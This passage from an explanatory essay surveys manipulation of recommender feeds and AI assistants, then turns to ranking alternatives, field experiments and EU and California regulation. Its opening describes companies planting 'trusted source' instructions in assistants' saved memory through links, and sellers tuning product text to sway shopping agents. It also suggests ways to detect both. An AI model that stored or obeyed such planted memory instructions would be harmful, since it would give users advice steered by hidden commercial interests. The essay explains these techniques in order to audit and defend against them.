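This is solid evidence that companies tried to influence assistants, but it doesn't show how often they succeeded. Microsoft demonstrated the method with an invented website, which then appeared in an assistant's saved notes as a trusted source. It did not report how many people clicked on the real buttons, how many assistants stored the instruction, or whether anyone received different advice as a result. It said success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several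 earlier cases in its own assistant, Copilot.

The technique resembles profile injection, but it alters a real user's profile instead of adding fake ones. It is therefore harder to detect by looking for coordinated accounts, but easier to detect by checking individual users. Most assistants let people read and delete their saved notes, and an employer can search its email for assistant links containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source".

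### Agents that shop, and sellers who write for them

Some assistants choose or buy products themselves. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested these agents in a mock online shop where the researchers randomly changed each product's position, price, rating and labels.

Every model favoured products in the top row, but the models preferred different columns. The agents were less likely to choose a product labelled as sponsored and more likely to choose one that the shop endorsed. The researchers then let another AI make small changes to a seller's product description to suit the buying agents. Some changes substantially increased the product's share of sales.

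In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), agents for customers negotiated with agents for businesses in a simulated market. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received. This made a quick reply worth 10 to 30 times as much as a better offer, so a seller who learned of it would invest in replying faster.

Developers have replaced the models in both experiments since then, so the exact preferences are out of date. The finding that models differ will probably last longer, since a seller who can test descriptions cheaply can adapt to each new model by trial and error, as creators do with a ranking. An honest rewrite might also help the buyer, for example by stating a kettle's capacity that the old text omitted. An investigator therefore has to check whether the new text adds true and relevant facts or only wording that the agent favours.

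### Adverts in chatbots

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the US in early 2026, and said it would label them and keep them from influencing the answers. General consumer law already covers much of this. The US Federal Trade Commission treats an advert as deceptive if its format makes people mistake it for independent advice. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans search results that conceal payment for a higher place, and this ban seems to cover a chatbot's list of recommended products. The Digital Services Act also requires designated services, which now include ChatGPT, to keep a public archive of the adverts they show.

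These rules apply to paid placement. They fit poorly when a company plants a note in an assistant's memory of a user or rewrites its own product page, because the operator receives no money and may not know it has anything to label. Labels could even make these hidden methods more attractive to companies if shopping agents keep avoiding sponsored products.

### A test for an assistant's advice

An auditor can look for all these influences by repeating one request and changing one thing at a time. Suppose Nora's assistant keeps recommending the same one of ten kettles. The auditor asks for a kettle 100 times under each of the following conditions, because an assistant can give different answers to the same question. The results are invented.

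| Condition | Times it recommends the kettle |
|---|---|
| Nora's memory, the shop's order, the sellers' descriptions | 62 |
| Same, but with an empty memory | 35 |
| Same as the first, but with the products in random order | 50 |
| Same as the first, but with neutral descriptions | 44 |
| Empty memory, random order and neutral descriptions | 12 |

Emptying the memory makes the largest difference, at 27 points. With 100 runs in each condition, the margin of error for a difference is about 14 points. The effects of memory and the descriptions are therefore probably real, but the 12-point effect of the order could be chance. A thousand runs in each condition would cut the margin to about 4 points.

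The auditor should keep the model version, date and location the same throughout. Neutral descriptions should give the same facts in the same format and at similar length. Preferably, someone who doesn't know which kettle is under suspicion should write them. If the shop labels some products as sponsored, the auditor can add a condition without the labels.

Nora's saved notes can affect the recommendation without any tampering, because she may have told the assistant that she wants a quiet kettle. The auditor should restore her notes and delete them one at a time to see which one changes the recommendation. If it's her wish for a quiet kettle, the assistant is working as intended. If it's a note that lists the manufacturer as a trusted source, and Nora doesn't remember writing it, the auditor can search her browsing history for the link that put it there.

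## Changing the ranking and checking the result

An operator can penalise unwelcome changes to users when training its feed, but most proposals alter the ranking more directly. They replace engagement with another signal, let users pick a different algorithm, or limit how closely a feed may follow someone's past behaviour. All of them have drawbacks, and each gives outsiders a new rule to study.

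### Ranking by what people say they want

An operator can occasionally ask users whether they want more posts like the one they have just seen. It trains a model to predict the answer for every post, including the many it never asks about, and gives that prediction a share of the score:

score = (1 − λ) × predicted engagement + λ × predicted "yes"

Suppose Sam has an 80% chance of watching a gambling clip to the end, but only a 30% chance of saying that he wants more. For a cycling video, the figures are 50% and 60%. If λ is zero, the gambling clip ranks higher, with a score of 0.80 against 0.50. The cycling video overtakes it once λ exceeds 0.5. The operator then loses viewing time, because Sam is less likely to finish the video at the top of his feed.

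People may also sincerely ask for posts that make them more hostile, such as attacks on the other political side. These attacks stayed common in the feeds Milli and colleagues built from what users said they wanted.

This ranking is harder to manipulate with fake accounts if the operator chooses at random which videos to ask about. Suppose someone controls 1,000 accounts, and each sees 500 videos a week, including one that person wants to promote. The accounts can give that video 1,000 likes. But if each account gets one question a week about a random video it saw, only about two of the questions will be about that video. A "Not Interested" button lacks this protection because users decide when to press it.

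### Ranking by agreement between opponents

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. A simple version scores each post by its approval in whichever group likes it less. The figures here are invented.

| Post | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Average | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack on conservatives | 60% | 4% | 32% | 4% |
| How a town kept its hospital open | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

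A ranking by average approval puts the attack first, and the bridging score puts the hospital first. The drawback is that the left-wing reader, who would probably have enjoyed the attack, gets a post she is less likely to respond to.

The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes a controlled test of this idea on Americans, half of them liberal and half conservative. 500 people voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on those topics, read a feed of three posts and stated their beliefs again. The researchers varied how they chose the three posts.

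People shown posts that their own political side had approved ended up with more polarized and less accurate beliefs than people shown any other selection. Bridging increased agreement between liberals and conservatives on some topics. A fifth method chose posts expected to make the group's judgements more accurate, and it improved accuracy compared with random and engagement-based selection.

Participants nevertheless rated the feeds from their own side as more "insightful". This is a problem for ranking by stated preference, because people may ask for more of what misleads them. The experiment measured beliefs right after participants saw three posts, so it can't show how months of such feeds would affect beliefs.

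*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) studies a related trade-off in a mathematical model. The recommender uses the user's social network, out to an adjustable number of steps from the user. Increasing that number reduces the clustering of opinions but lowers satisfaction. However, the model defines satisfaction as how close a post is to what the user already thinks, so some conflict between satisfaction and reduced clustering follows from the definition.

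#### Faking agreement

The bridging score gives great influence to whichever group likes a post less. Suppose 1,000 conservatives have judged the attack in the table and 40 approved. If its author adds 300 fake conservatives who all approve, its approval on the right rises to 340 out of 1,300, or 26%, and the attack overtakes the hospital story. Fake accounts can also lower a post's score. If 300 fake conservatives reject the hospital story, its approval on the right falls from 25% to 19%.

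The accounts would need a convincing history of conservative behaviour, which should make them more expensive than ordinary purchased likes. An operator could respond by giving less weight to new accounts, but this would also reduce the influence of real newcomers.

Some bridging systems score a post by its text instead of by who approves of it. A campaign can game these without fake accounts. For example, it could ask a language model to write several versions of an attack that include a personal story and expressions of sympathy, then keep the one that scores best.

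### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested bridging and related methods on real feeds. Three of the rankings came from a competition judged by experts, and the researchers added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension intercepted the first 30 to 50 items that Facebook, Reddit or X sent to a participant's computer. A server then reordered, removed or added posts before the participant saw them.

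The analysis covers 9,386 Americans, whom the researchers randomly assigned to one of the five rankings or to a control group with unchanged feeds. The table gives the effects, in standard deviations, on an index of affective polarization. The index combines how warmly people feel towards each party with how comfortable they would be having friends in the other party.

| Ranking | What it changed | Effect on polarization |
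|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not significant |
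| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |
| All five combined | | −0.027 |

All five estimates were negative, but the differences between the rankings could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show which ranking is best. The researchers had decided in advance to report the combined result, which corresponds to a fall of 1.5 points out of 100 in the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties. Participants felt warmer towards the other party but also cooler towards their own.

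General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence or beliefs about how many others support it. They also didn't improve knowledge of the news, even though that was the purpose of Add News.

Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The exception was Diverse Approval, which reduced time on X and had no significant effect on the other two. The researchers don't know why the services differed. The increase on X is evidence that an operator's existing ranking doesn't always hold people's attention as well as it could.

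Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the services, by 0.038 standard deviations on a four-question index. Most of this drop came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both added posts from accounts that people didn't follow and perhaps pushed out posts that they valued. The ranking that raised bridging posts and lowered toxic ones had no significant effect on experience, so it seems the most promising of the five.

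### Whether so small an effect matters

An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is hard to notice in any one person. A randomly chosen participant who was given the new rankings would be less polarized than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if the rankings had no effect.

Stray and colleagues note that affective polarization in the US has risen by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, so the 1.5-point change would reverse about two and a half years of that rise. They also note that the ten-day reranking study on X found a similar effect of 2.1 points. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the figure from X covers only feelings towards the other party, while the 1.5 points also include people's cooler feelings towards their own.

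One-time treatments such as conversations and quizzes reduce polarization by an average of 5.4 points, but these effects wear off. An operator can leave a ranking in place for everyone indefinitely. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's own announcement, calls the effects of such a change permanent and potentially compounding. Six months is long enough for most of the novelty to wear off, but it isn't evidence that the effect would grow for years.

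The researchers expect a larger effect if a whole service adopted one of these rankings, partly because the extension couldn't change feeds on phones. If participants did a quarter of their reading on a computer, and the effect grew in proportion to the share of the feed that changed, changing the whole feed would have an effect of 6 points instead of 1.5. Nobody has tested whether the effect grows that way. People who become less polarized also share less polarizing material, so changing everyone's feed should affect what their friends see.

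Their other reason is that creators would adapt. Politicians who now gain reach by attacking opponents might write more constructively if the ranking rewarded it. But they might also learn to make attacks sound compassionate, and a test on so few users couldn't detect either response. The new ranking's effect on viewing time might also differ once creators adapted, so the finding that engagement need not suffer is as uncertain as the expected gain when applied at full scale.

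The effect itself is also somewhat uncertain. The researchers registered ten main outcomes, and a strict correction would lower the significance threshold from 5% to 0.5%. The polarization result probably wouldn't meet that threshold, since they report it as significant at the 5% level and others at the 1% level. Answers to short weekly questions in participants' feeds showed no significant effects. But the result agrees in direction with the earlier reranking study and with an experiment in which Facebook users subscribed to news from the other side.

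Some of the team are now building open-source recommenders for Bluesky, a social network where users can choose between feeds made by different people. These feeds will run on phones as well as computers. But because people will choose the feeds themselves, comparing their users with everyone else won't show the feeds' effects as clearly as random assignment did.

### Letting users choose the algorithm

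If users could switch to a different recommender without leaving a service, the operator would have less power over what they see. Some researchers would go further and have independent companies supply the recommenders, an arrangement called middleware. Either way, users must be able to tell which recommender serves them better.

*Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) tested this with 284 Americans who chose between lotteries. Each lottery paid $0, $5 or $10 with stated probabilities. Schleef first measured how much risk each participant liked to take and used this to calculate how much each lottery was worth to them. One algorithm ranked the lotteries by this value, and the other ranked them by this value minus their cost to the imaginary platform.

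For example, a cautious person might like a safe lottery that pays $4 on average as much as a riskier one that pays $5. The second algorithm would rank the safer lottery higher because it costs less to provide. Participants did ten rounds with each algorithm, labelled only "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2". They chose lotteries worth 70 cents less on average with the second algorithm. Allowing for their attitudes to risk, they were 57 cents worse off per round.

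Schleef then gave them a dollar, which they could spend to influence which algorithm they would get for ten more rounds. Each algorithm had a 50% chance by default, and raising one's chance cost two cents per percentage point. On average they paid 14 cents towards the better algorithm, which raised its chance to 57%.

People's willingness to pay for the better algorithm is weak evidence of good judgement, because those who had gained more from it were not reliably willing to pay more. Their gains, the time they saved and the order of the algorithms together explained only about 3% of the differences in what they paid. Paying was also a poor bargain, since a full dollar would have raised the chance of getting the better algorithm by 50 percentage points, which was worth about 0.5 × $0.70 = $0.35.

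People choosing between real feeds would know more about the subject than these participants knew about lotteries, and would have months to compare. But the participants' choice was easier in other ways, since only the probabilities varied and every lottery had a calculable value. There is no such figure for a feed that slowly makes someone angrier. Schleef concludes that a choice of algorithms may not protect consumers by itself, though a service might be able to charge for better recommendations.

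Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large services to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, meaning automated predictions about a person from their data. A user who switches to it loses the benefits of personalisation. The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues suggests another limit of this option, because switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on people's political attitudes.

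Letting users choose among feeds also lets third parties use the feeds they offer to promote things. A kettle manufacturer might run a popular feed of kitchen advice, and a political group might run one of local news. Each would control its feed's ranking without having to game it. Requiring feed providers to disclose their owners and payments would help, but users would still have to read the disclosures. But a service with many popular algorithms would be harder to game from outside, because a post that suited one ranking might do badly in another.

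### Limiting repetition and personalisation

An operator can keep engagement-based ranking but restrict it. TikTok tries to avoid showing a series of similar videos on subjects that may become harmful through repetition, a practice it calls dispersion. A stronger restriction is to rank without personal data.

The choice of limit matters because a rule can break up runs of similar videos without greatly reducing how many a person sees. Suppose a teenager watches 200 videos a day, 120 of them about sadness, and sometimes gets 12 sad ones in a row. A rule against showing two in a row would cut the longest run from 12 to one, but the feed could still contain 100 sad videos. Limiting sad videos to 10% of the feed would allow only 20. An operator that used the first rule and reported only the longest run could claim a large improvement, even though the teenager's total exposure had hardly changed.

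These limits depend on software that recognises the subject of a video. Creators can evade it with coded hashtags, or by disguising a video about extreme dieting as one about cookery. A lower limit also affects more people with good reasons for their interest, such as someone who watches videos about grief after a death in the family.

A chronological feed doesn't need software to identify what posts are about. But it showed Facebook users more untrustworthy material in 2020, and a third party can game it by posting more often.

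### The sleep reminder that kept people awake

A change that seems certain to reduce engagement can increase it if the recommender learns from people's reactions to the change. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a spring 2022 campaign on one of China's largest short-video services. For the campaign, 28 celebrities recorded friendly videos of under 30 seconds that told viewers it was late and time to sleep.

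For a random 10% of users, the service added a small bonus to the scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. It stopped adding the bonus for a user once one reminder had appeared in their feed. The bonus therefore changed at most one recommendation per user, and people on the service typically receive about 400 a day. The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 from the rest.

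During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the bonus, and total use was 2.18% higher. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1% higher for six more weeks. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

Only 18.5% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose 93% among people who saw a reminder because of the bonus. That percentage is misleading because it compares the extra time with the average for all users. The people who received reminders were using the app at night, so their normal late-night use was higher than average and their percentage increase was smaller.

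#### What the recommender learned

Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign gave the recommender data about tastes it had missed. If a system predicts that someone will dislike celebrity videos, it rarely shows any, so it gets little evidence that the prediction is wrong. The bonus made the system show one anyway. When viewers responded well, the system updated its predictions for them and kept showing them related material after the campaign ended.

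The changes in people's feeds fit this explanation. In the campaign week, the share of recommendations about games rose by 3.9%, anime by 2.2% and celebrity entertainment by 1.5%, while the share about books fell by 2.4%. These are relative changes, so games went from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%. Subjects that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos gained the most. Similar shifts lasted for the next eight weeks.

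The randomised comparison is strong evidence that the campaign increased late-night use, but the evidence for how it did so is less direct. The videos may also have advertised celebrities, and people who watched more celebrity videos as a result would have changed their own feeds. Viewers watched a larger share of what the system showed them in almost every category, which could mean that the recommendations suited them better or that the campaign had made them keener to watch.

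In either case, a test that ended with the campaign would have missed most of the consequences. An operator running a public-interest campaign could exclude some users' reactions to it from the training data. If late-night use stayed high only among users whose reactions the system had learned from, that would confirm the explanation by Luo and colleagues and suggest a remedy.

The result suggests that discovery can be harmful. The system may have kept people awake by finding videos they actually enjoyed.

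### What EU law requires of a recommender

The Digital Services Act doesn't ban engagement-based ranking. Article 27 requires services to explain the main factors in their recommendations. Article 34 requires the largest services to assess the serious risks their design creates, including risks to elections, public health, children and users' mental well-being. Under Article 35, they must then reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

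A regulator who relies on these articles has to show that the company failed to examine a risk properly or that its remedies don't work. This is much easier than proving manipulation, because the regulator doesn't have to prove that a feed changed any particular person's preferences or that anybody intended it to. The company's internal documents are often good evidence of these failures.

#### The findings against TikTok

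On 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached both duties. The case concerns "rabbit holes", in which users who watch videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image get more and more of them. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials knew of no earlier enforcement action anywhere against a large service's engagement-based recommender.

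Investigators wanted to test the effect of repetition, so they studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, instead of on signals such as viewing time.

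In its 2025 risk report, TikTok accepts that repeated exposure to some permitted videos can harm well-being. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how the company concluded that its measures had reduced the risk from "Medium-High" to "Medium". TikTok gave one rating to a broad category that also included extended use and comparing oneself with others. It didn't state how much repetition its dispersion measures allow. As evidence of improvement, it cited the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges.

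As Isola points out, those removals can't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that TikTok leaves up. Testing it requires measuring how often, and for how long, users still receive a harmful sequence. The number of people who have used a tool such as the refresh button doesn't measure that either.

TikTok may already have better evidence. According to a Bloomberg report that Martin cites, the company made design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included a 16-year-old American who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His death doesn't establish that the changes would have saved him, but comparing the whole control group with other users could show how much the changes reduced harmful sequences.

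Suppose 4% of users in the control group received more than 50 videos about sadness in a day, compared with 3.6% of everyone else. The changes would have prevented a tenth of these cases. The law doesn't specify whether a tenth is enough to count as effective, so the two sides could accept the same data and still disagree about whether the changes worked. Testing safety measures is also difficult because the clearest evidence comes from having a control group, which leaves some people without protection.

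TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The company can examine the Commission's evidence and reply before any final decision or fine. The Commission has kept its exact testing methods secret so services can't prepare for them. This is sensible, but it prevents independent researchers from checking whether the test accounts behaved like real users.

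The Commission had already challenged TikTok's endless scrolling in February. TikTok replied that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). A third preliminary finding, in July, concerned the protection of minors.

New laws may go further. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a KIDS Act, which would stop services from relying only on engagement to recommend material to children. Unless the final text sets a minimum weight for other signals, a service could comply by giving engagement 99% of the weight and children's stated wishes 1%.

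#### The ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

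A regulator who wanted to apply this to Sam's gambling would have to show much more than under the Digital Services Act. Sam's lost savings might count as significant harm, but it would be harder to show that Sam would not otherwise have gambled. The system only needs to have the distorting effect, even if that was not its objective. But it must also use a prohibited technique, and showing people more of what they watch may not be one.

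The same article also bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if they distort behaviour and cause significant harm. This could cover a feed that exploits children or people in severe debt, but tiredness isn't one of the listed vulnerabilities.

### California's law and the free-speech argument

California's SB 976, passed in 2024, takes a simpler approach. It prohibits services from giving a child a feed that selects posts using information about that child, unless a parent agrees. Exceptions include posts from accounts the child has chosen to follow. The state doesn't have to prove that a particular feed was harmful or that its operator assessed the risks badly. From January 2027, the law as passed also requires companies to take reasonable steps to determine users' ages.

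NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the law as a violation of free speech. It argues that choosing and ordering posts is an editorial judgement, like a newspaper's choice of articles, and that children have a right to receive lawful speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court accepted that a service expresses itself when it selects posts according to its own standards. The Court did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that "respond solely to how users act online".

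In September 2025, a federal appeals court refused to block the restriction on feeds as a whole, partly because its legality may depend on how each company's algorithm works. The court blocked a separate rule about hiding the number of likes on posts. The dispute is on appeal after a further ruling in August 2026, so the courts have not finally decided what the state can restrict.

The design of the ranking could therefore affect its legal protection. A company can argue that people choose the weights in its formula, and that valuing a reply ten times as much as a like expresses a view about what deserves attention. The state can respond that the formula only predicts what a child will do next and contains no opinion about any post. A company that says its weights express a view will find it harder to argue elsewhere that its feed merely gives users what they want.

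Companies also make the practical argument that personalised feeds are useful. Without them, a teenager who loves astronomy would have to search for it, and might instead see whatever the accounts she follows post. The evidence from Netflix and Facebook suggests that people use a service less without personalisation, although less use isn't always a loss to the user.

California's law leaves that decision to parents. The Commission's approach would let TikTok keep recommending videos about astronomy, and even about sadness, if it gave more weight to what users ask for and could show that its safeguards interrupt harmful sequences. This preserves more of a feed's usefulness, but it is harder to enforce because someone has to keep measuring the results.
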